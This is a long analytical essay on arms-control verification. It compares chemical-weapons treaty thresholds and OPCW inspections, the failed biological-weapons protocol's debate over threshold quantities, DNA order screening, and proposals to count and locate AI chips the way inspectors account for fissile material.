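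For everything else the treaty sets thresholds, and the amounts in the table are per year. The thresholds for Schedule 2 come from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Those for Schedule 3 come from *Part VIII*, on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) site, and those for unlisted chemicals from *Part IX*, on the US site. The Schedule 1 figure is from Perry Robinson's summary.

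| Chemicals | The state declares a site above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: the other two poisons | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, all together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
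| Any one unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The thresholds for Schedule 2 apply to making, processing or consuming a chemical, while those for Schedule 3 and the unlisted chemicals apply only to making it.

The last two rows cover what the treaty calls "discrete organic chemicals", which include nearly all carbon compounds. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. The UK government (2016), in guidance for companies expecting an inspection, explains that the treaty covers plants making discrete organic chemicals because their equipment is versatile. Inspectors visit because of what else these plants could make, and have little interest in the unlisted chemicals they already produce.

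Unlike the IAEA's significant quantities, these thresholds are not estimates of how much someone needs for a weapon. Senior people from the chemical industry took part throughout the negotiations, and Perry Robinson called the trigger for inspections "clearly a compromise". He doubted that a simple quantity was the best way to find the plants most open to abuse. His doubt seems justified, since a small plant with flexible equipment may be a greater worry than a huge one that can make only one product.

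### One plant's year

Suppose a British company imports 40 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor from Germany every year and converts all of it into a textile finish.

Governments had until 1 November 2025 to declare to the OPCW how much each Schedule 2 plant was expected to make, process or consume in 2026, and when. Britain sent its declaration on 23 September. If the company then decides to run an extra batch, the government must declare it at least five days before work starts. By 31 March 2027, Britain must report what the company's plant actually produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported during 2026, and for what purposes.

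At 40 tonnes, the plant is well above the 10-tonne inspection threshold. Inspectors first visit a newly declared site within a year and assess its risk based on how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site usually stores and how easily somebody could convert the plant to making poisons. The assessed risk influences how often they return. The OPCW picks dates the company cannot predict, gives 48 hours' notice and may not inspect a site more than twice a year.

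The inspectors then have up to 96 hours to check that the plant contains no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs that somebody has diverted the precursor to a prohibited use. They may see storage areas, pipes, waste tanks and the outside of the reaction vessels, and they take samples. According to Perry Robinson, an agreement negotiated for each site limits them to the areas that handle the declared chemical. They write a preliminary report the next day and a final one within ten days after that. If the British government cannot clear up a discrepancy to the Director-General's satisfaction, the matter goes to the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states.

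Perry Robinson expected inspectors to visit such a plant perhaps once every three years. In Britain the wait appears to have been longer. From 1997 to 2025 British organisations filed 348 annual declarations of Schedule 2 activity and received 48 inspections, about one for every seven declarations, although some of the sites must have been too small to inspect. In 2025 nine organisations declared such activity, and inspectors visited none of them.

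Plants that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals get lighter inspections. A computer chooses the plants at random, giving some weight to geography and to what the OPCW knows about each site. The company has five days' notice, the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours, and inspectors see the records only if the government agrees that it would help.

### Matching imports with exports

The company's 40 tonnes also appear in national trade figures. Germany declares how much of the precursor it exported to Britain, and Britain declares how much it imported from Germany. The OPCW compares the two numbers and, if they differ, writes to both governments to encourage them to review their data together.

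The quantities that exporting and importing countries declare often differ, and Rautenbach and Kumar describe the mismatches as a long-standing issue. If a cargo leaves port on 30 December and arrives on 4 January, the exporter reports it in one year and the importer in the next. Officials mix up their units, governments disagree about when to count a mixture, and some have no law requiring traders to report. Members did not agree on what "import" and "export" meant until 2008, when they adopted definitions based on the physical movement of the chemical across a border, excluding goods in transit.

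Sometimes there is nothing to compare because a state has not filed a declaration. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that met the March 2026 deadline for 2025 figures, six of which reported no relevant activity. For 2024, the total eventually reached 101 of the treaty's 193 members, with Kuwait filing almost a year late. Most of the others probably have little or nothing to declare, but a state that files nothing for that reason looks the same as one that has failed to report. Pearson's *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* (2002), an account of a NATO workshop in Bratislava, already recorded a wish for every member to submit a declaration, even an empty one.

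### How many inspections the OPCW carries out

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at plants making unlisted organic chemicals. It planned 210 for 2026, though the Director-General warned in March that rising costs and worsening security might make the full programme impossible. The budget provides for 241 in 2027, which the UK government welcomed as a return to an earlier level in its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*. By the end of August 2025 the total since 1997 was 4,891, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background document for a UN conference.

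The treaty also caps the number of inspections at Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites in any one country. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. Britain had about 70 such sites in 2024, assuming one for each organisation that filed a declaration. Its limit was therefore six, and it received six inspections.

The limit of 20 takes effect at 340 sites. A country with 1,000 sites would receive at most 20 inspections a year, so each site could expect one about every 50 years. A site's chance of inspection is therefore lowest in the countries with the largest chemical industries. This is a strange way to design a verification system, but it is understandable because those countries had the most to lose from inspections when the rules were negotiated.

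### Why nobody closes a chemical balance

The OPCW could not calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) from the textile company's declaration. The declaration contains no stock figures and does not have to state how much of the precursor the company bought inside Britain. Inspectors can do some of this calculation on site from the plant's records, but nobody combines the results for different plants. When one company sells a chemical to another in the same country, the declaration identifies the buyer only by type.

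The main problem, which better paperwork would not solve, is that a chemical reaction destroys the substance inspectors are trying to track. Plutonium is still plutonium after a plant has dissolved it, dried it and pressed it into pellets, so an inspector can measure it at every stage. Once the textile company has used its 40 tonnes of precursor, none is left to weigh. An inspector can check the company's claim only by working backwards from the amount of finish it made, using the expected yield. If the yield is uncertain by 3 per cent, the inspector cannot account for 1.2 tonnes. At a plant that consumes 50,000 tonnes of phosgene a year, an uncertainty of 1 per cent would be 500 tonnes.

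Declarations for Schedule 3 sites are too imprecise for material accounting. A company reports its output only as a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) lets governments state their national totals in kilotonnes. These chemicals move in bulk between thousands of plants, whereas the IAEA has to follow plutonium through only a handful of large ones. The OPCW also has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity or alarm level, so even if it could measure a discrepancy precisely, it would have no threshold for deciding whether the discrepancy was a concern.

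Most chemical plants are Schedule 3 or unlisted-chemical sites, where the treaty directs inspectors in particular to verify the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can do this without material accounts. A plastics factory has no legitimate use for sarin, so a trace of it in a sample would be strong evidence of a violation, whatever the factory's records showed. The traces of uranium that inspectors detected at undeclared sites in Iran were useful for the same reason.

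Schedule 1 is the exception. Very few facilities make these chemicals, and 24 states declared plans for 2026. Britain's declarations cover storage as well as production, acquisition, consumption and trade. Inspectors could use such figures to draw up something like a nuclear material balance. Scarcity makes this possible, as it does for plutonium, but these chemicals are scarce because the treaty leaves almost no lawful reason to make them.

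### Adding the Novichok agents

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. They were not on any of the lists when one poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding them to Schedule 1, and Russia made proposals of its own. The treaty has a simplified procedure for such technical changes, but a single objection sends a change to the full conference of members. CBW Events (2019) reports that on 9 April 2019 Russia objected to one of the Executive Council's two decisions and Burundi objected to the other. Russia later suggested changes to the part of its proposal that had caused the most difficulty, and the United States and Britain reacted well.

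The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The decision came about 20 months after the attack, and the listing took effect 27 months after it. This was the first change to the lists since the treaty began, and it also added some carbamates, another group of nerve agents. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls the decision an important case of cooperation at a time when members mostly accused each other of cheating.

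Counting from the attack understates how long the treaty's members took to amend the lists. Participants in Pearson's workshop discussed the Novichok agents in 2002 and rejected the idea that they fell through a gap in the treaty, since the lists "were never intended to be, and never could be, comprehensive". They were right about the law, but they also thought it might be too early to amend the lists, and nobody succeeded in doing so for another 17 years.

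Since Novichok agents were already illegal as weapons, listing them changed only the routine duties. A defence laboratory that keeps a sample to test detectors now has to count it towards the 1-tonne ceiling, and its government has to declare any facility that makes such agents above the threshold. The OPCW published guidance on these duties in January 2020. Inspectors can also now check for undeclared Novichok agents when they take samples, because the treaty has them test for *scheduled* chemicals and the agents became scheduled in June 2020.

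Adding Novichok agents to the schedules earlier would probably not have prevented the Salisbury poisonings. Routine inspections cover only the sites that a government declares, and a government that makes poison for assassinations will not declare the laboratory where it does so.

### What inspectors may look for

Perry Robinson feared in 2000 that a crisis might reveal that inspectors could see only the chemicals on their lists. But no inspectorate can watch every poison. The OPCW carries out about 200 inspections a year, too few to keep up with the plants that governments have declared, and an unlisted poison could come from almost any laboratory.

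In 1998 Perry Robinson wrote that there can be "both too much and too little verification", because inspections are a burden and members have to feel better off inside the treaty than outside it. He thought the National Authorities had to deal with the unlisted chemicals.

The warning no longer describes where inspectors go, since almost two-thirds of the industry inspections in 2025 were at plants that make unlisted chemicals. It still seems right about what inspectors look for, because they search those plants for listed chemicals.

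The treaty's wording makes some inspections narrower than they have to be. At Schedule 2 sites, the general aim is to verify that activities comply with the Convention, so an unexplained stock of an unlisted poison would clearly be relevant. At Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites, the general aim is only to verify that activities match the site's declaration. Members could extend the wider aim to all sites without paying for more inspections.

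Companies reasonably object that an inspector who identified everything in a sample would learn a good deal about their unpublished products. Industry accepted the treaty partly because its negotiators promised strict protection for trade secrets. A rule that let inspectors ask only about highly toxic substances with no evident commercial use would reduce the risk but not remove it. Pearson's workshop wanted inspections to be more flexible and to rely more on judgement. The treaty's 24-hour limit leaves little time for that, and the workshop questioned whether it was long enough.

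The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspicions that fall outside the routine system, which works from lists. Any member can demand one at short notice, anywhere on another member's territory, and it can concern any chemical. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours. Perry Robinson worried that the procedure might turn out to be unworkable, and Pearson reported that practice runs had shown significant logistical problems. By October 2025, after the treaty had been in force for more than 28 years, no state had requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure remained untested in a real case.

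## The dispute over lists and threshold quantities for biological agents

Between 1995 and 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the treaty. They could have copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, which uses lists and thresholds to decide which plants inspectors visit. Russia wanted to go further and proposed definitions of the BWC's main terms, lists of agents, and limits on how much of each agent a laboratory could hold. Opponents replied that such limits make little sense for living things and would weaken the ban.

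### Why a weight limit does not suit a living organism

Unlike eight kilograms of plutonium, a culture of bacteria can grow by itself, and it can double within an hour. If a species divides every half hour, a single cell has about a million descendants after ten hours (20 doublings), and in theory a milligram becomes a kilogram in the same time. In practice, growth stops when the cells run out of nutrients or room, so the final stock depends much more on the size of the equipment than on the size of the first sample.

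An inspector who measures a culture learns only what the laboratory has that day. The staff may have destroyed a much larger stock the week before, and they can quickly grow another. Material accountancy would not help much, because a microbial stock can grow or shrink without anything entering or leaving the laboratory. A government could obey almost any limit by keeping a small sample until it wanted a weapon, and many hospitals and vaccine institutes have good reasons to keep samples of the same agent. Model weights raise a similar difficulty, since anyone with one copy can make more.

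Toxins are a partial exception. They do not reproduce, so a measured quantity stays accurate until somebody makes more. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) already counts two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, towards its one-tonne ceiling on the most restricted chemicals. But many toxins come from living organisms, and a laboratory that keeps the organism can usually produce more.

### What Russia proposed

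The negotiators met as the Ad Hoc Group, under a mandate that BWC members agreed in 1994. They were to consider "definitions of terms and objective criteria", such as lists of agents and toxins and "their threshold quantities". According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), Russia demanded this part of the mandate as a condition for supporting any negotiations.

The attribution of the threshold proposals to Russia rests on Ward's account, because the group's drafts do not identify the countries behind most proposals. Ward is a harsh critic of the talks who thought their mandate doomed them from the start and suspected Russia of protecting an illegal weapons programme. UN records do show that Russia was still submitting papers on definitions in 1999, including the two-page *Article 2, (Definitions) and criteria* (1999).

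At the group's second session, in 1995, Russia proposed defining more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon", "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict". Ward recounts that a Canadian delegate asked, with heavy irony, whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty simply because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to treat the list of agents as a complete list of possible biological weapons, while other delegations saw it as a set of examples. Finally, Russia proposed threshold quantities. Inspectors would have presumed that a site holding less than the threshold was complying, and treated a larger amount as initial evidence of a violation.

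The drafts show more clearly what was at stake. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) contains a "rolling text", a running draft of the protocol with square brackets around wording that delegations had not agreed on. One bracketed definition described a biological weapon as something "specifically designed" to cause harm, with "for mass destruction" as an alternative. If negotiators had chosen that alternative, a government could have argued that a toxin meant for a single dissident was not a biological weapon. Another bracketed definition limited "hostile purposes" to use by one state against people, animals or plants in another state with which it was not in a military conflict. That seems to leave out attacks by terrorists and by governments on their own citizens.

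Some delegations objected to defining any terms in Article I of the BWC, which contains its ban. In their view, a definition would amend the Convention without following its amendment procedure. Others replied that a verification mechanism needed definitions, and that these would not change the Convention.

### The threshold articles

The 1997 draft would have allowed a state to store up to a set quantity of each listed agent at sites that develop and test protection against biological weapons. Each limit would have been based on the agent's potency, using a method in an annex. In a worked example for one toxin, a site could keep 300 effective doses, each roughly the amount that affects half the test animals. The limits did not apply to material in day-to-day use or to the production of vaccines and other medical products. A site could therefore have exempted much of its stock by describing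 it as being in day-to-day use.

Directly below this article, the draft has a rival paragraph, also in brackets, that rejects thresholds as an attempt to "limit the scope of Article I" and therefore "of no value for this Protocol". Such a rebuttal is unusual in a draft treaty and shows how far apart the delegations were.

Two years later the negotiators were no closer to agreement. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) contains two versions of the threshold article, both in brackets, which together include four kinds of threshold.

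| Proposed threshold | What would follow if a site exceeded it |
|---|---|
| Lower | The state reports this each year in a yes-or-no form |
| Upper | A breach, since the site may not hold more |
| Total received or produced in a year | The site accounts for the agent, and the state declares it |
| Amount in store now | The state notifies the new treaty organisation at once |

The last two rows come from a proposal that the group had not yet discussed. Under it, other states could have demanded an explanation if a state exceeded a threshold, and the organisation could have required the state to prevent an excess if there were well-founded concerns. The negotiators had not agreed a value for any of these thresholds.

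### The "safe harbor" objection

Ward argued that Russia's proposals would create legal "safe harbors" for work with an offensive purpose. The Harvard Sussex Program used the same phrase when it refused to put a minimum quantity into its draft criminal treaty. The argument below draws on both, and on a long footnote that opponents of thresholds added to the 1997 draft.

1. The BWC bans any quantity of an agent that has no peaceful justification, however small.
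2. The justified quantity depends on the work. A vaccine producer may need litres of a culture that a diagnostic laboratory needs only in a test tube.
3. Any fixed number will therefore be higher than some sites can justify.
4. If a treaty allows every site to hold that number, a site below it no longer has to justify what it holds.
5. A government planning a weapon can keep its stock below the number until it is ready to grow more.

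The threshold would then legalise some of what the BWC now forbids. Opponents added that a defence laboratory could use its allowance to conceal offensive work, and that a stock at the threshold could exceed it "within a matter of hours".

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third follows from them. The claim that a limit implies a permission is more open to challenge. The CWC's one-tonne ceiling does not allow anyone to keep half a tonne of nerve gas for an attack, because the general-purpose criterion still applies below the ceiling. The BWC protocol could have included a similar rule by stating that a stock below the threshold might still be illegal.

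A sentence saying that stocks below the threshold could still be illegal would have answered most of the legal objection, but it would also have removed much of what Russia wanted. Inspectors would still have to ask what a small stock was for, so the threshold would settle very little. The sentence also wouldn't change the fact that most biological agents reproduce, so a small stock can be grown into a large one. The chemical ceiling has some practical value because a country has to manufacture each additional kilogram from precursors, many of the important ones being on the treaty's lists. The objection therefore seems right for most biological agents, though its biological part is stronger than its legal part.

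### The case for agreed terms

Supporters of thresholds still had a serious argument, because the BWC requires a "justification" for every stock but does not define an adequate one. An inspector who finds a freezer full of anthrax samples in a military laboratory has to decide whether the number is reasonable. The laboratory's government will probably say that it is, and inspectors from a rival country may disagree. With an agreed threshold, inspectors would at least know when to ask questions, as IAEA inspectors do when a significant quantity of plutonium is missing.

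The BWC Ad Hoc Group recorded this view in the same footnote as the objections. Supporters of thresholds called them "essential for an effective verification regime" and pointed out, correctly, that the 1994 mandate mentioned threshold quantities by name. They denied that thresholds would affect the scope of the Convention's ban, which is plausible for the lower threshold in the 1999 draft, since exceeding it would only have led to a declaration, but much less plausible for an article that lets states store a set amount.

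Russia's other positions make it hard to believe that better verification was its main aim. Ward reports that Russia first wanted investigations to require authorisation from the UN Security Council, where it has a veto. It later proposed a slow review procedure that excluded evidence from defectors, and it opposed any investigation of suspicious disease outbreaks. American delegates pointed out that these rules would have prevented an investigation of the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, near an illegal Soviet weapons facility. The Russian delegation replied that tainted meat had caused the outbreak, although President Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 to offensive weapons work there.

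This evidence of Russia's motive is circumstantial and comes from one side, but it counts against the claim that Russia wanted precise terms so that inspectors could do their job. It doesn't settle whether thresholds were a good idea, since a government can make a sound proposal for bad reasons.

### Lists that only trigger declarations

The drafts also included a compromise: a list of agents would determine which sites a state had to declare but would not change what the BWC prohibits, so growing an unlisted virus for an attack would still be illegal. The CWC uses its Schedules in the same way.

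By October 1997 the BWC Ad Hoc Group had a list of 42 human pathogens and toxins that delegations considered relevant, "in particular for initiating or triggering declarations", though that phrase was in brackets. It also had lists of animal diseases and of plant diseases and pests. One bracketed entry was *Thrips palmi*, the insect at the centre of Cuba's complaint against the United States that year, so the lists were not purely a scientific matter. The 1999 draft would have let a conference of members add or remove agents as science advanced.

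Under the proposed rules, a listed agent was usually only one of several triggers for a declaration. A state would have had to declare every laboratory with the highest level of biological containment, whatever it worked on. Other proposals used the capacity of a site's fermenters, the vessels in which microbes grow, usually with a threshold of 100 litres. The 1999 draft also suggested that states declare any biodefence site that used more than a certain number of person-years of scientific work.

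Numerical thresholds work better for fermenters than for stocks of microbes. A fermenter's capacity does not change overnight, and an inspector can read it from the outside. Capacity is still poor evidence of purpose, because brewers and drug companies own large fermenters too. Even so, a capacity threshold gives inspectors somewhere to start without permitting anyone to hold a particular amount of a pathogen.

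The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text in 2001, and the United States rejected it that July. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) quotes the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, who said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. These objections applied to the whole approach of declarations and inspections, not only to thresholds.

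Ward believed that the talks would have failed even without the American decision, because Russia, Iran and others would have held out for their demands. Dando and Whitby, who supported the protocol and worked on a University of Bradford project to help its negotiators, attribute more of the failure to American policy. They cite Mahley's later admission that Washington criticised other countries' proposals without doing the work to develop alternatives. Both accounts may be true. Dando and Whitby also point out that the protocol was meant to make biological work more transparent, so the complaint that it could not verify compliance partly faulted it for not doing something its drafters had never promised.

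### The dispute since 2022

After the talks collapsed in 2001, some countries that had seemed to obstruct them began to support verification enthusiastically, as Dando and Whitby note with surprise. Russia is now among those asking for a protocol. In its December 2022 paper, *Proposals to Improve Biological Security and Enhance Confidence-Building Measures*, it called for new negotiations on a binding agreement with lists of pathogens, toxins and specialised equipment, and with "an effective verification mechanism". The paper did not mention threshold quantities.

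That omission could mean that Russia has given up on thresholds or that it is saving them for the negotiations. The 1994 mandate refers to threshold quantities, so Russia could raise them again. When BWC members set up their current working group in 2022, they stated that doing so did not replace or change that mandate.

The BWC Working Group has avoided the old dispute by postponing most of the substantive work. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) recommends creating another group to develop measures on compliance and verification. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site inspections, and ways to investigate allegations. The draft's section on verification does not mention lists of agents or thresholds. It requires any measure to be "clearly tied to specific obligations under the Convention", and a limit on quantities would be hard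 to reconcile with that condition because the Convention contains no such limit.

Members hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but the December session closed with about half of the draft agreed, according to CBW Events (2025). An extra session in February 2026 ended with modest progress on its final day and a new draft from the chairman, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). In August, delegates borrowed language from the Convention's prohibitions to reach a compromise on what the new group could discuss about verification. By the end of that session they had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

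The percentage overstates how close the group was to agreement. The working group decides by consensus, and members can withdraw their support for any paragraph if they do not accept the complete report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, and reports that the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. The group had one more session, due to end on 11 December 2026, before members were to take up its work at a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that failure could send the whole process back to "square one".

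Even if members adopt the October 2025 draft, the question of lists will stay open for years. The new verification group would report to the review conference after next, which members expect to hold in 2032. If members then want declarations, they will have to decide which laboratories must file them, and they will probably need a list of agents to do so.

### Screening DNA orders by list or by function

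The 1997 draft also contained an early alternative to naming organisms one by one. In a bracketed passage, the BWC Ad Hoc Group proposed to cover genetically modified organisms that carried disease-related sequences from listed agents. It also proposed to cover any modified organism, listed or not, whose new characteristics would put it in one of the World Health Organization's two highest risk groups.

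Companies that make synthetic DNA now face the same choice. A customer sends a genetic sequence as a file, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Many companies check orders first to avoid supplying part of a dangerous pathogen to someone who should not have it.

The older method compares the order with known sequences from a list of controlled organisms and toxins. Two companies using the same list and software will get the same answer, and a regulator can check their work. But a list covers only threats someone thought to include. The method can also produce false alarms, because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives.

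Screening by function means predicting what a sequence would do in a living cell, such as whether it codes for a toxin or helps a microbe infect people. In principle, this covers harmful genes that come from unlisted organisms or are designed from scratch, and it could also clear ordinary genes that happen to come from listed pathogens. But biologists do not know what many genes do, and a gene's effect can depend on the organism that carries it. A company that relies on predicted functions will make mistakes that are harder to explain to a customer or a court than a match with a list.

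It seems sensible to use a list of known sequences as a clear legal minimum and functional analysis to catch what the list misses. The list will cover a smaller share of what a customer could order as AI tools get better at designing proteins unlike any found in nature. Neither method can reveal the purpose of an order, because a vaccine developer and a weapon-maker might order the same gene. The company selling the gene therefore also has to find out who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for that customer's work.

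## Whether AI chips can be counted like fissile material

Counting is a good way to control plutonium but a poor way to control bacteria. Comparing the two suggests six tests for whether inspectors can control something by counting it. The table applies these tests to plutonium.

| Test | Why counting depends on it | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy it | A stock could otherwise grow between inspections | Passes |
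| Few can make it | Inspectors have to watch every source | Passes, since it takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant |
| Inspectors can detect it | An accurate count of the declared stock is no help against a hidden one | Passes at close range, because it is radioactive |
| It stays put or leaves a record | The books would otherwise soon go out of date | Passes at stores and reactors, less well at large bulk plants |
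| A fixed amount is dangerous | Inspectors have to know how large a gap matters | Passes, since the IAEA has used 8 kg for decades |
| Permitted use looks different from prohibited use | Inspectors could then recognise misuse when they saw it | Mostly fails |

Plutonium does badly on the last test because a reactor produces it whatever the owner intends. The IAEA can manage without knowing the owner's purpose, because a state breaks its agreement just by taking the material away.

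A treaty that limited how many chips a state may own could work the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors would check declarations of ownership and look for hidden data centres under such a cap, and could ignore what the chips were computing. A treaty that limited what owners may train would require inspectors to check how the chips were used as well.

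### Why states accept some inspections and refuse others

States have accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear plants but have agreed on almost no limits for drones or anti-satellite weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two properties of a technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need a great deal of access to detect cheating. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is in wide use, inspectors who come to check one weapon will see many other secrets, as they would in a shipyard that builds several kinds of vessel.

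| | Niche technology | Technology in use everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states limit inspectors' access and rely partly on their own intelligence |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: inspectors need deep access, and states can afford to give it | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: the "dead zone" |

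Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies and found that arms control had failed for almost all of those in the dead zone. They acknowledge that politics also affects the outcome.

AI models look like a dead-zone technology. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies the theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular tasks. Companies and armies can use the same model and easily switch it from one job to another. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. Hickey thinks compute offers the best chance of telling uses apart, although the same chips can run a climate simulation or a military one.

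AI chips are a narrower technology than the models they run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts state-of-the-art AI chips at less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. An inspector can read the chips' identity numbers in a server hall and learn little about the owner's other business, but checking what the chips are computing may expose medical records, unreleased products or military plans. Counting chips therefore seems to belong beside nuclear technology in the table, while checking their use is in or near the dead zone.

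### Making, finding and locating chips

A chip has to be made in a fabrication plant and can't be copied like a file. Very few plants can make the best chips. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Belfield notes that the nuclear trade is less concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

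This advantage may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Regulators may therefore face a deadline that nuclear inspectors never have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review by a computer engineer at the University of Chester, suggests that the concentration could stop being useful to regulators by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones.

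Chips are harder to detect than plutonium because they give off no radiation for a customs officer's instruments to pick up at the border. Inspectors can detect a large number of chips running in one place, because the site needs heavy power lines and cooling, and its heat shows up on infrared images. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, which draw 23 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sixteen H100s draw only 11 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens.

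A real example, the language model BLOOM, falls between these. Its training took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and, according to figures that Ansari reports, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, less than many large office buildings use. Developers can also spread training over several sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether this will work for the largest models, but it makes looking for enormous buildings a less reliable way to detect training.

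A chip in a data centre usually stays in its rack, but it is small and easy to resell. Inspectors could check its location by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within about 300 kilometres of the sender. The owner can delay the reply but not speed it up. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen reference servers would be enough for these checks, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

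### Counting chips like fuel assemblies

Inspectors would count chips much as they count sealed fuel assemblies at a reactor. Each chip is a separate item that can carry its own number, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could check an operator's declaration of its AI chips. They would choose identity numbers at random from the declaration, have the operator produce those chips, and check that nobody had tampered with them. Requiring chips to stay at each site for a minimum time would stop operators from claiming that the chosen chips had left the day before.

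A number printed on the casing would be weak evidence of a chip's identity, since someone could copy it onto a dummy. The H100 has secret keys built in at the factory, so in principle it can prove its identity electronically. But Nvidia designed those features to protect cloud customers from each other, and they do not protect the chip against an owner with laboratory equipment.

The IAEA's sampling formula also works for chips. The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to check at a data centre with 100,000 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing.

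| Smallest loss that matters | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 230 |
| 100 chips | 2,277 |
| 16 chips | 13,404 |

The work of checking chips depends almost entirely on how few chips a treaty treats as dangerous. Checking 230 chips is easy, but checking 13,404 by hand would be a large job at a single site. A secure electronic check could cover all 100,000.

The main obstacle to a chip inventory today is that no international body has the power to demand one. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The equivalent of a nuclear inventory is a confidential report listing the chips, processors, memory and networking equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates the feasibility of such a report as low because of this lack of authority.

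### A balance for chips

With a registry in place, a state's chip account would look like a nuclear one:

missing chips = opening stock + chips made or bought − chips sold abroad − chips destroyed − chips found installed or in storage

Suppose a state starts the year with 500,000 chips, buys 200,000, sells 15,000 and destroys 5,000. It should have 680,000. If inspectors find 678,800, then 1,200 are missing.

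That is less than 0.2 per cent of the stock. At an enrichment plant, the IAEA would expect a gap of that size from measurement error alone. Chips are counted individually, so measurement error could not explain the gap, and the state would have to show that staff had miscounted or had thrown away broken chips without reporting it. The gap also matters in practice because the missing chips, if they were H100s, could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at a typical training efficiency.

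Each entry in the account needs its own check. Baker sets out a hypothetical system, mostly adapted from nuclear arms control:

| Entry | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|
| Made | Instruments on chip-making machines, records of materials bought, monitoring of everything that leaves the plant |
| Sold or in transit | Matching reports from seller and buyer, cameras during transport, a check on arrival |
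| Installed or stored | Random samples of identity numbers, cameras, searches for chips that the operator has not declared |
| Destroyed | Inspectors or cameras at the destruction site, or storage until the chips are obsolete |
| Hidden elsewhere | Satellite images, purchases of data-centre equipment, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites |

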